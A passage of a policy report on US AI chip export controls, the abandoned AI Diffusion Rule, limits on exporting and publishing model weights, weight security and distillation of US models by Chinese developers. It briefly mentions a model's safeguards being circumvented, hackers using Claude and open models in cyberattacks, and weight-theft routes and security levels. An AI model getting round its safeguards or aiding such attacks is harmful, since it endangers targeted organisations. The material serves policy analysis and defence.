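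Beijing denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Domestic lobbying may matter more than Beijing's opposition. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). The act would have required chipmakers to serve US buyers before Chinese ones, and BIS partly adopted this idea in the supply condition of its January rule. The 2026 measures have better prospects because Senator Scott approved their inclusion just before Huang's hearing, and the hearing strengthened support in both parties.

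### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up Chinese substitutes?

The case for controls starts with the US lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors controls, estimated that if no US chips reached China, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. It estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would reduce that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7, depending on how many H200s China bought and the precision at which developers ran them.

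Chinese factories cannot easily make enough AI chips to replace those restricted by US controls. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, almost 80% of an H200's on paper. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

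Even if Huawei met that plan, the chips would have the combined speed of about 210,000 B200s, which would cost a little over $8 billion at $40,000 each. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centers in the three months to October 25, 2026. The comparison is rough, since Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and Huawei makes other AI chips, but these differences are too small to close the gap. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster.

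Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the best-known case against the controls. He told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. The argument is that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and their work makes the chips more useful to everyone else. On this view, controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's software and guarantee customers for Huawei while its products are still inferior. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

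Huawei has also found ways to compensate for weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that it delivers well over one and a half times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system while using about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so it can accept the higher power use. But each system needs five times as many chips, so China cannot build such systems at scale if it is short of chips.

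The controls have very likely sped up China's shift to domestic chips, but it is hard to say by how much. Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry on a large scale by 2014, years before the controls. When Washington offered the H200, a much better chip than the H20, Beijing held back most purchases, which weakens the argument that sales would keep China dependent. A government that wants its companies to use domestic chips can restrict imports even when the United States allows sales.

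Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier, so there is little sign that losing the Chinese market has left it short of money for research. A harder objection for supporters of controls to answer is that the US lead in models is much smaller than its lead in chips. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Smuggled and rented chips, distillation and efficient engineering have helped Chinese developers keep up. More computing power still lets US companies run more experiments and serve more customers, but a 20-to-1 advantage in new chips would not give their best models a proportionate advantage in capability.

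Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon the decisive advances in AI will come. Someone who expects them within a few years should value a temporary lead in computing power highly, even if Huawei ends up stronger in the 2030s, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades should worry more about which country's hardware and software the rest of the world adopts. In either case, China's ability to replace Nvidia depends on making advanced chips in large numbers, which requires better chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act could therefore have a larger long-term effect than the Blackwell ban, even though the ban has received more attention.

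## Limits on where computing power may be concentrated

Until January 2025, US chip controls mostly determined which countries could buy advanced chips. On January 13, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much computing power could go even to countries on good terms with the United States, and how much of its own computing power a US company could place abroad. No other federal rule has limited what share of its chips a company may keep in a given place. The Trump administration abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so there is no evidence of how it would have worked in practice.

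### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted many sales based on where the buyer was located and headquartered.

- **Top group:** the United States and 18 allies and partners (Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan). Companies based in these places could buy chips for use there without a license if they promised, among other things, not to pass them to buyers outside the group.
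- **Middle group:** about 150 countries, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the new limits applied here.
- **Bottom group:** China, Russia, Iran and 20 other places, nearly all under a US arms embargo. The existing strict controls continued.

BIS used two tests to decide whether a country belonged in the top group. The country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and local companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served interests they shared with the United States. The limits also depended on where a company was headquartered, so a Singaporean company could not escape them by building in Germany.

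### What a middle-group country could buy

There were four ways to get chips into a middle-group country. BIS set the limits in TPP.

| Route | Limit | In H100 chips | Counts against the country's quota? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year | About 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary license | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 | Yes |
| National approval | 5.064 billion TPP per company in each country by 2027 | About 320,000 | No |
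| Universal approval | Shares of the company's own total | No fixed number | No |

Because BIS set the quota in TPP, a country that bought newer chips would have received fewer of them. The 790 million TPP would have covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), officials would normally have approved licenses until a country reached its quota and refused them afterwards. A government could double the quota by giving the United States assurances. The White House said these would align that government's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with US policy. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the official list of countries that had given these assurances was still empty in July 2025.

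The White House said the small-order exception would cover the overwhelming majority of chip orders, such as those from universities and hospitals. Sellers had to ship directly to the recipient, without a distributor. But the limit applied to each recipient separately, so a smuggler could set up 30 companies that each bought the maximum and bring in 51,000 chips a year, more than the country's quota for three years. Anthropic, which supported the rule, asked the Commerce Department to lower the exception's limit for this reason.

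The other two routes were for approved data center operators, which BIS calls validated end users. A company with national approval could build in one country, and its allowance grew each quarter. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense think tank IDSA, explains that the quarterly figures are cumulative, so the 2027 figure includes all the company's earlier purchases. Universal approval was open only to companies from top-group countries and let them build in any top- or middle-group country after giving BIS 180 days' notice of a new site.

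Chips belonging to approved operators did not count against a country's quota, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The quota therefore limited purchases by unapproved buyers, not the total computing power in the country.

### The shares for a US company

A US company with universal approval had to follow three limits, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in its guidelines for approved operators:

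- at least 50% of its AI computing power had to be in the United States;
- at least 75% had to be in the top group, including the United States;
- at most 7% could be in any single country outside the top group.

A US cloud company that owned one million identical chips would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the top group as a whole. It could put the remaining 250,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would need at least four countries to place them all. It could, for example, put 70,000 each in India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates and 40,000 in Poland.

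Since the limits were percentages of the company's own total, it could expand abroad only if it also expanded elsewhere. If the company already had 70,000 chips in India, adding 7,000 there would require another 93,000 in other countries. BIS measured the shares in TPP, so a company could not meet the limits by keeping its old chips at home and sending fast new ones overseas.

The rule counted only chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so it would have constrained Microsoft and Google much more than OpenAI, which rents nearly all of its hardware. The shares were also a condition only of universal approval, so a US company that built only in the top group of countries could have used that group's exemption and kept most of its chips in Britain or Japan.

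Under the 7% limit, a US cloud company with a million chips could have placed 70,000 of them in a middle-group country such as India, while all the unapproved buyers there would have had to share a quota of 50,000. Much of the middle group would probably have rented its computing power from large US companies. The Biden White House said openly that it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails".

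### Why BIS wanted the limits

BIS argued that any export of advanced chips or models increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without license requirements. But BIS thought US developers needed some large data centers abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it limited their overseas capacity instead of banning it.

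*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a good case for having the government set these limits. Cloud companies build where electricity is cheap, construction is easy and subsidies are generous. They have little reason to consider whether the host government is friendly with Beijing, and each new site is another place from which chips can be diverted. A company that always chose the cheapest site could leave the United States dependent on data centers in a few Gulf or Southeast Asian countries.

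The White House also wanted to keep "frontier training at home". Besides meeting the location shares, approved operators needed BIS's permission to use more than 10^26 operations to train a closed model outside the top group of countries. They could still run finished models there for customers. Harithas says the aim was to keep middle-group countries at least one generation behind the frontier.

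The country quota was a weak way to achieve that. Fifty thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A single buyer that obtained a country's whole quota and put the chips in one cluster could have trained a model at the threshold. BIS was relying on buyers to divide the quota, and on frontier models using far more than 10^26 operations by 2027. A small order was much safer, since 1,700 chips would have needed almost five years to reach the threshold.

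The rule also gave Washington leverage over its partners' security. To get approval, an operator had to:

- remove advanced Chinese AI chips and networking equipment from its supply chain;
- report its chips to BIS twice a year, site by site;
- have an outside assessor certify its security every year;
- screen staff for past work for the governments or militaries of bottom-group countries;
- build server rooms without windows, and have either constant patrols or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response time.

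There was some reason to think this would work. The Emirati company G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment because it wanted US technology and a partnership with Microsoft. A worldwide rule would have offered every large buyer a similar bargain without separate negotiations.

### Offended allies, scarcity and the Chinese alternative

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32 were in the middle group. The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule, saying the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The division made little sense within the EU's single market, where companies are used to moving equipment freely between France and Poland.

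Supporters could reply that Polish hospitals and universities would rarely have needed more than 1,700 chips, and that US cloud companies could have built large data centers in Poland under universal approval. That answers most of the practical complaint but not the political one, which is that Washington put Poland, whose soldiers served alongside US troops, in the same group as countries with no US alliance. BIS could have fixed this with little loss of security by adding all EU and NATO members to the top group.

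The second objection was that the quotas would create an artificial shortage. India, with 1.4 billion people, got the same quota as Malta, with about half a million, and neither could trade its allowance. Nvidia was already selling nearly every advanced chip it could get made, so in the short run the rule would have affected who got the chips more than how many were made. But a buyer planning a data center for 2027 needed to know it could get chips then. A quota that could run out during construction would have been a serious risk, especially as BIS had not said what would happen after 2027.

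Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that buyers facing this uncertainty would turn to China. At the time China had little to sell them, since Huawei made relatively few AI chips and Chinese companies wanted those themselves. The objection is stronger in the long run, because countries choose suppliers for many years and Huawei could cite the rule as evidence that Washington might cut them off.

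The location shares were better policy than the uniform quotas. They would have prevented heavy dependence on any one foreign host while letting US companies keep growing abroad. The quotas caused most of the diplomatic trouble and, as the training calculation shows, gave only modest protection.

### What replaced the rule

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials to ignore it, and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally removed the text 18 months later. The location shares were still in the federal regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

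*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed several forms the rule's replacement might take, including a stricter worldwide system without country groups, controls aimed at smuggling routes in Southeast Asia, and direct deals with individual governments. The administration has since tried versions of all three.

During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it was building at home. This commitment is close to the Biden rule's 50% share, but Washington negotiated it with a foreign government. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip has a TPP of at least 36,000, so each company could buy more than one and a half times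 the computing power that the Biden rule would have allowed all unapproved buyers in its country combined.

The administration was also promoting exports through the American AI Exports Program. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* traces the program to a July 2025 executive order that directed officials to select and promote "full-stack" packages of US AI technology. The Commerce Department took proposals from April to June 2026 and planned to decide on each within 60 days of finding it complete (Federal Register, 2026).

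When BIS eased its policy on H200 sales to China in January 2026, lawyers were still waiting for the promised replacement, as Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, pointed out. A draft then emerged that was in some ways stricter than Biden's rule. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that it would have applied even to the 18 allies and partners in Biden's top group. It had three levels:

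1. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get a simpler review.
2. For larger orders, the buyer would need the Commerce Department's approval before it could even apply for a license. It would have to disclose its business activities and allow US officials to inspect the site.
3. An organization putting 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would need its government to give security assurances, and in practice would have to invest in US AI infrastructure.

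Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the first level looked lenient but would bring small buyers worldwide under US supervision. Their argument is reasonable, since Biden's rule allowed comparable orders without a license.

For very large projects, though, the draft was more permissive than Biden's rule. Two hundred thousand GB300s have a combined TPP of at least 7.2 billion, nine times the old country quota and well above the limit for a nationally approved company. Biden's rule would have refused such an order from a middle-group company, whereas the draft would have allowed it in exchange for investment in the United States. An investment requirement would bring more computing power to the United States, but it would not make the foreign site secure, because careless operators can also invest. Inspections and government assurances address security more directly.

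The administration withdrew the draft but continued to work on new export rules, according to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. As of early December 2026, no general federal rule made chip purchases depend on US investment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule adopted in November, formally rescinds the worldwide license requirement. Its new restrictions include a license requirement for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The Commerce Department can add more countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

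The second restriction applies worldwide and depends on who uses the chips. Exporters need a license if they know a data center will give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that this total covers all of an operator's sites that work together as one system, so dividing a customer's work among linked data centers does not avoid the threshold. The license requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Operators already serving them above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

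The threshold is strict, since a developer with 760 H100s would need about ten years to reach 10^26 operations, though it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in four or five months. Biden's limits on how a company divided its computing power among locations would have let a US company rent some of its chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers for work below the frontier. The new rule restricts those customers but lets the company put as many chips in Malaysia as it likes. Since November 19, 2026, therefore, no federal rule has set the share of its computing power that a company must keep in the United States.

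### Concentration in a few companies

No federal rule caps one company's share of the nation's or the world's computing power, and the AI Diffusion Rule would not have done so either. Its percentages limited how each company could distribute its own chips among countries, so a company that owned 90% of the world's AI chips could have complied by locating them within those limits.

Antitrust law is the nearest thing to a limit. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, a company with monopoly power breaks the law if it gets or keeps that power by excluding competitors, but not if it simply builds more data centers. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Under federal guidelines from 2023, which the Trump administration kept in February 2025, a merger is presumed illegal if it gives the combined company more than 30% of a market and makes that market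 noticeably more concentrated. Merger law does not apply when a company buys chips from Nvidia for its own use.

Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers are harder to classify. In a typical deal, the cloud company invests billions of dollars in a developer, which agrees to spend much of the money on the investor's computing services. The cloud company gets a large customer and a share in the developer's success without buying it outright. Some of these deals avoid the advance notice that merger law requires. Amazon, for example, invested in Anthropic through notes convertible into shares, and buyers of such notes generally do not have to notify the government until they convert them.

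Under Biden, antitrust officials mostly gathered information. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, ordered three cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet) and two AI developers (OpenAI and Anthropic) to explain their partnerships. In a report published on January 17, 2025, FTC staff found that the cloud companies had gained various rights to consultation, control and exclusivity, along with a share of the developers' revenue or profits. The staff warned that the deals could make it hard for developers to switch providers, give the cloud companies sensitive information about rivals, and leave other developers short of computing power.

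The staff did not conclude that any deal was illegal. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, dissented from part of the report, and Trump made him chairman three days later. The FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft's cloud and AI business in late 2024, and the Justice Department had taken the lead in investigating Nvidia.

The Trump administration has continued some of this work. The FTC kept the Microsoft investigation open, and Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency had sent formal demands for information to Microsoft's competitors. But the Justice Department narrowed its demands on AI investments. In November 2024 it had asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, as part of the remedy for Google's illegal search monopoly. In March 2025 it dropped that request, saying a forced sale could have unintended consequences,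 and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. In its AI Action Plan, the administration then told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

Through early 2026, neither administration had sued to block or undo a major partnership between a cloud company and a frontier developer. The exclusive arrangements that worried the FTC's staff had become less restrictive without a court order. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power in January 2025 and its right of first refusal that October, and OpenAI soon signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic agreed to buy computing power from Microsoft as well as from Google and Amazon. Developers now have more choice among the large cloud companies, but they still depend on the same few suppliers, which own stakes in several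 developers.

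## Controls on the spread of models

Limits on chips affect who can train a new model but do little about a finished one, which is a file that people can copy. A model can spread in five ways. Its developer can publish the weights, send them abroad, or sell foreigners access to the model over the internet. A thief can take the weights, and a competitor can reproduce some of the model's abilities by distillation.

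| Route | What the federal government can use today |
|---|---|
| Publication of weights | Nothing |
| Theft | Criminal laws on hacking, trade secrets and economic espionage, which apply after the theft |
| Distillation | Laws on fraud and trade secrets, and sanctions, none of them designed for it |
| Export of weights | General export rules on embargoed countries, weapons programs and some military users; letters to single companies |
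| Cloud access to a model | Letters to single companies, on disputed legal ground |

No general federal rule requires a private developer to protect its weights at home, either.

### The 2025 control on weights

BIS came closest to a general rule in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. Though better known for its chip quotas, the rule also required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) to any other country.

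The control started at 10^26 training operations, the same threshold Biden had used for reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that controlling smaller models would achieve nothing because they were already on computers around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. The bureau knew of no existing model that reached the threshold, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). Perkins Coie put the threshold at about double the largest training runs of the time. OpenAI and xAI probably passed it a month later.

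Companies based in the top group of countries could receive weights without a license, even at their own data centers in a middle-group country such as India, if those sites were secure enough. License applications for nearly everyone else faced a presumption of denial. BIS justified this by arguing that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's abilities forever and pass them on.

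The security conditions, which AGORA reproduces, were unusually specific. Operators had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. Any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months could carry only a narrow set of approved requests, such as questions to the model. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits takes up one terabyte, which a thief could extract in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second. Home broadband is far faster than that, so the restriction would have covered almost every useful connection.

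BIS did not restrict online access, so customers in countries such as Brazil could have kept using US chatbots. Foreign employees of US developers could also have kept working with the weights. The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off both groups.

The control's broad reach over foreign developers would have weakened it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over closed models trained abroad if the developer used chips made with US technology, which covers nearly all advanced chips. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), Gibson Dunn calls the scope of this claim "breathtaking" and doubts that BIS could enforce it or that foreign developers would hear of it.

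BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no license. This was sensible, because nobody has much reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. Because open models trail closed ones by well under a year, most closed models would probably have stayed under the control for only months.

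No developer had to apply for a license, because BIS abandoned the control along with the rest of the rule. The text was still in the federal regulations in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), so the weights control was formally in place when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Lutnick relied on other powers, and the control would have been of little use to him because it did not cover online access. BIS formally repealed the rule that November.

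### How open-weight models stayed exempt

BIS placed no controls on published weights, however capable the model. A US developer that needed a license to send its weights to a partner in Poland could instead have posted them online without one, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them. Few companies would release their best model to avoid applying for a license, but the exemption meant that the control protected only weights that developers already wanted to keep secret.

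The policy followed a July 2024 report that Biden's 2023 order had requested from the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. The agency assessed marginal risk, meaning how much more harm someone could do with an open model than with closed models, search engines and other tools they already had. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting later models.

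NTIA saw benefits in publishing model weights because it lets more organizations do AI research, reduces a few large companies' control of the market, and lets users run a model without sending their data to anyone. It also acknowledged that published weights could help rival countries and undercut US chip controls.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that no open model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. It concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now". For example, small companies had used open models to build translation tools, and independent researchers had used them to study defenses against cyberattacks.

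Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved federal policy from tolerating open models to promoting them. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but argued that US open models could become a worldwide standard in business and research. It also proposed giving startups and universities easier access to the computing power they need to work with open models.

The White House's framework for pre-release review, completed in August 2026, continues this policy. It explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios. Tech Brew suggests that the administration wants more US-made open models. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) observes that the largest and best open models of 2026 came from China, with rare exceptions such as Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron.

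### Should Washington restrict publication?

Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in 2026 asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. ComplexDiscovery reports that the list roughly doubled within a day and that OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, joined it.

The best argument against restricting open models is that the United States cannot stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. If it restricted only its own developers, attackers would use Chinese models, and so would the hospitals, startups and foreign governments that want a model they can run themselves. Closed models also leave customers dependent on a few suppliers, which can raise prices or, as Anthropic had to do in June, withdraw a product.

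*Beyond the Binary* (2026), by contrast, emphasizes that publishing a model is irreversible. When someone found a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could take the model offline and add a better classifier, but the developer of an open model can do neither. CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University, adds that open models give US adversaries abilities they would otherwise have to pay to develop.

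Open models also catch up with closed ones quickly. In August 2026, Britain's AI testing institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. If that gap holds, an open model would match its hacking abilities between October 2026 and January 2027. Keeping Mythos 5 from the public therefore gives defenders only a few months to fix their software.

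Attackers and foreign militaries already use open models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used an open model from China's Alibaba to write commands for searching infected computers and copying their files. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers tied to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models to answer questions about military intelligence.

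Neither case shows that open weights gave anyone a decisive advantage. The Ukrainian malware used the model for commands that a competent hacker could have written. One of the best-documented AI-run hacking campaigns of 2025 used a closed model, Claude. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used it against about 30 organizations. The company could investigate because the hackers' requests passed through its servers, and it banned their accounts. Someone who runs an open model on their own computers gives the developer no such record, so the known cases probably understate how much attackers use open models.

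A ban on US open models would do little good while the best open models are Chinese. The case for testing US open models before release is much stronger, because testing is most valuable when a release is irreversible. Yet the White House framework covers only closed models, which a company can withdraw. *Beyond the Binary* proposes using a rigorous risk assessment to decide how openly to release each model. US developers could voluntarily have CAISI do some of that testing, though this would not affect Chinese releases.

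Axios reports that in 2025 the administration discussed an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The NSA and the White House cyber office considered an official warning against using Chinese models, and the Commerce Department weighed trade restrictions on their developers. Some of these steps could protect US businesses from a model with hidden flaws, but attackers could still download the model from a site in another country.

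### The free-speech obstacle

A law against publishing model weights would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance or requiring permission for it.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to post encryption source code online. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before they did. The ruling therefore isn't binding, but in 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

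Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers read source code to understand ideas and nobody reads a trillion numbers that way. The government would argue that publishing weights is more like distributing a machine. A 2001 appeals court ruling supports this approach. The judges accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

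Under that reasoning, the government would have to show that a restriction served an important interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing every model above a compute threshold would probably fail, since compute is only loosely linked to danger. An order covering one model that had given testers substantial help with a biological weapon would have a much better chance of being upheld.

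In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after others published similar information. A court order against a model would be just as useless once enough people had downloaded the weights.

Restrictions on Chinese models could infringe Americans' First Amendment rights. Foreign companies operating abroad have no such rights, but the Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign political publications. The emergency-powers law behind Biden's cloud proposal also bars the president from blocking imports of "informational materials", a term that might include model weights. The government avoids most of these problems when it only declines to use a model itself.

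### Theft and the security of weights

Weights have leaked several times. In February 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked one of its models. The best-known US prosecution involved secrets about hardware rather than weights. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage in January 2026 for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China.

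None of these cases involved a foreign government taking the weights of a frontier model. But a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer might not notice the theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, provides the most widely used scale for weight security. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the building, and sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

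| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
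| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable intelligence services | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 could not be achieved in 2024, and that reaching it would take about five years and help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, much like those in the BIS rule. Anthropic said the protections were meant to stop most attackers but not the most sophisticated ones, such as well-resourced governments.

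The federal government has mostly given advice on securing models. In April 2024 the NSA and its partners published a guide to running AI systems securely, which recommends storing weights separately and restricting every connection to them. The AI Action Plan told the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help developers protect their models from hackers and disloyal employees. Biden's reporting requirement made companies describe their security, but it set no minimum standard and ended in January 2025. His export rule would have set a minimum standard, mainly for sites abroad.

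Developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect files that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to produce, so level 3 security is probably in their own interest. At levels 4 and 5, the company would pay for the security and accept slower research, but much of the harm from a theft by a foreign government would fall on people outside the company. This is a good argument for a federal requirement, or at least for federal funding. Requiring level 5 would be premature if no company knew how to meet it, but the government could start by requiring level 3 and announce a date for level 4.

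### Distillation by foreign developers

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so it doesn't require breaking into a developer's systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told Congress the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models, using intermediaries to hide where the requests came from.

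Competitors made these accusations, but the numbers are plausible. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to retrain its smaller models in January 2025. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the full set would have cost about $240,000 at $15 per million tokens, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

It is much less clear how far distillation explains China's progress. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could help with a particular skill, such as grading answers, but they could not replace the trillions of tokens used to train a model from scratch. A developer also needs a capable model and plenty of chips to use what it copies. Stopping distillation entirely would probably widen the US lead less than the size of these campaigns suggests.

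Developers prohibit distillation in their terms of service, but a US company would struggle to enforce a contract against a company in Hangzhou. Copyright is of little help because US law does not protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. A trade secret claim is hard to make when the developer shows its model's answers to any paying customer. The use of false identities is easier to prosecute as fraud, if prosecutors can find out who used them.

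The government has stronger measures against the developers themselves. A law that took effect in January 2023 requires sanctions on foreigners involved in significant thefts of US trade secrets, though officials would first have to decide that distillation qualifies. BIS could also add a developer to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. That would make it harder for the developer to buy US technology, but BIS has advised that using software online is generally not an export.

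So far, officials have mainly complained about distillation and offered to help companies. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of distilling US models on an industrial scale and promised to share information with the companies affected. Axios reported in August that senior officials were becoming more vocal about the issue.

A requirement to verify customers' identities would address the problem more directly. Biden's unfinished rule for cloud companies covered rented computing power, and a similar rule could cover accounts for using models. But the accounts Anthropic identified averaged only about 670 exchanges each, no more than an ordinary programmer might make in a few weeks. Checking only large customers would therefore miss them, while checking everyone would burden millions of legitimate users. Developers would probably catch more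 by comparing payment details and internet addresses across many accounts, including those at other developers. The government could help by telling them which addresses and payment networks its intelligence agencies have linked to Chinese developers.

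## Federal research and testing against threats from foreign governments

Federal research and testing are supposed to limit damage in advance, whereas laws on theft and fraud mostly apply after a foreign government or company has taken something. Federal money pays for tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and weapons work, evaluations of foreign models, research on protecting weights and data centers, and tools for defending ordinary software.

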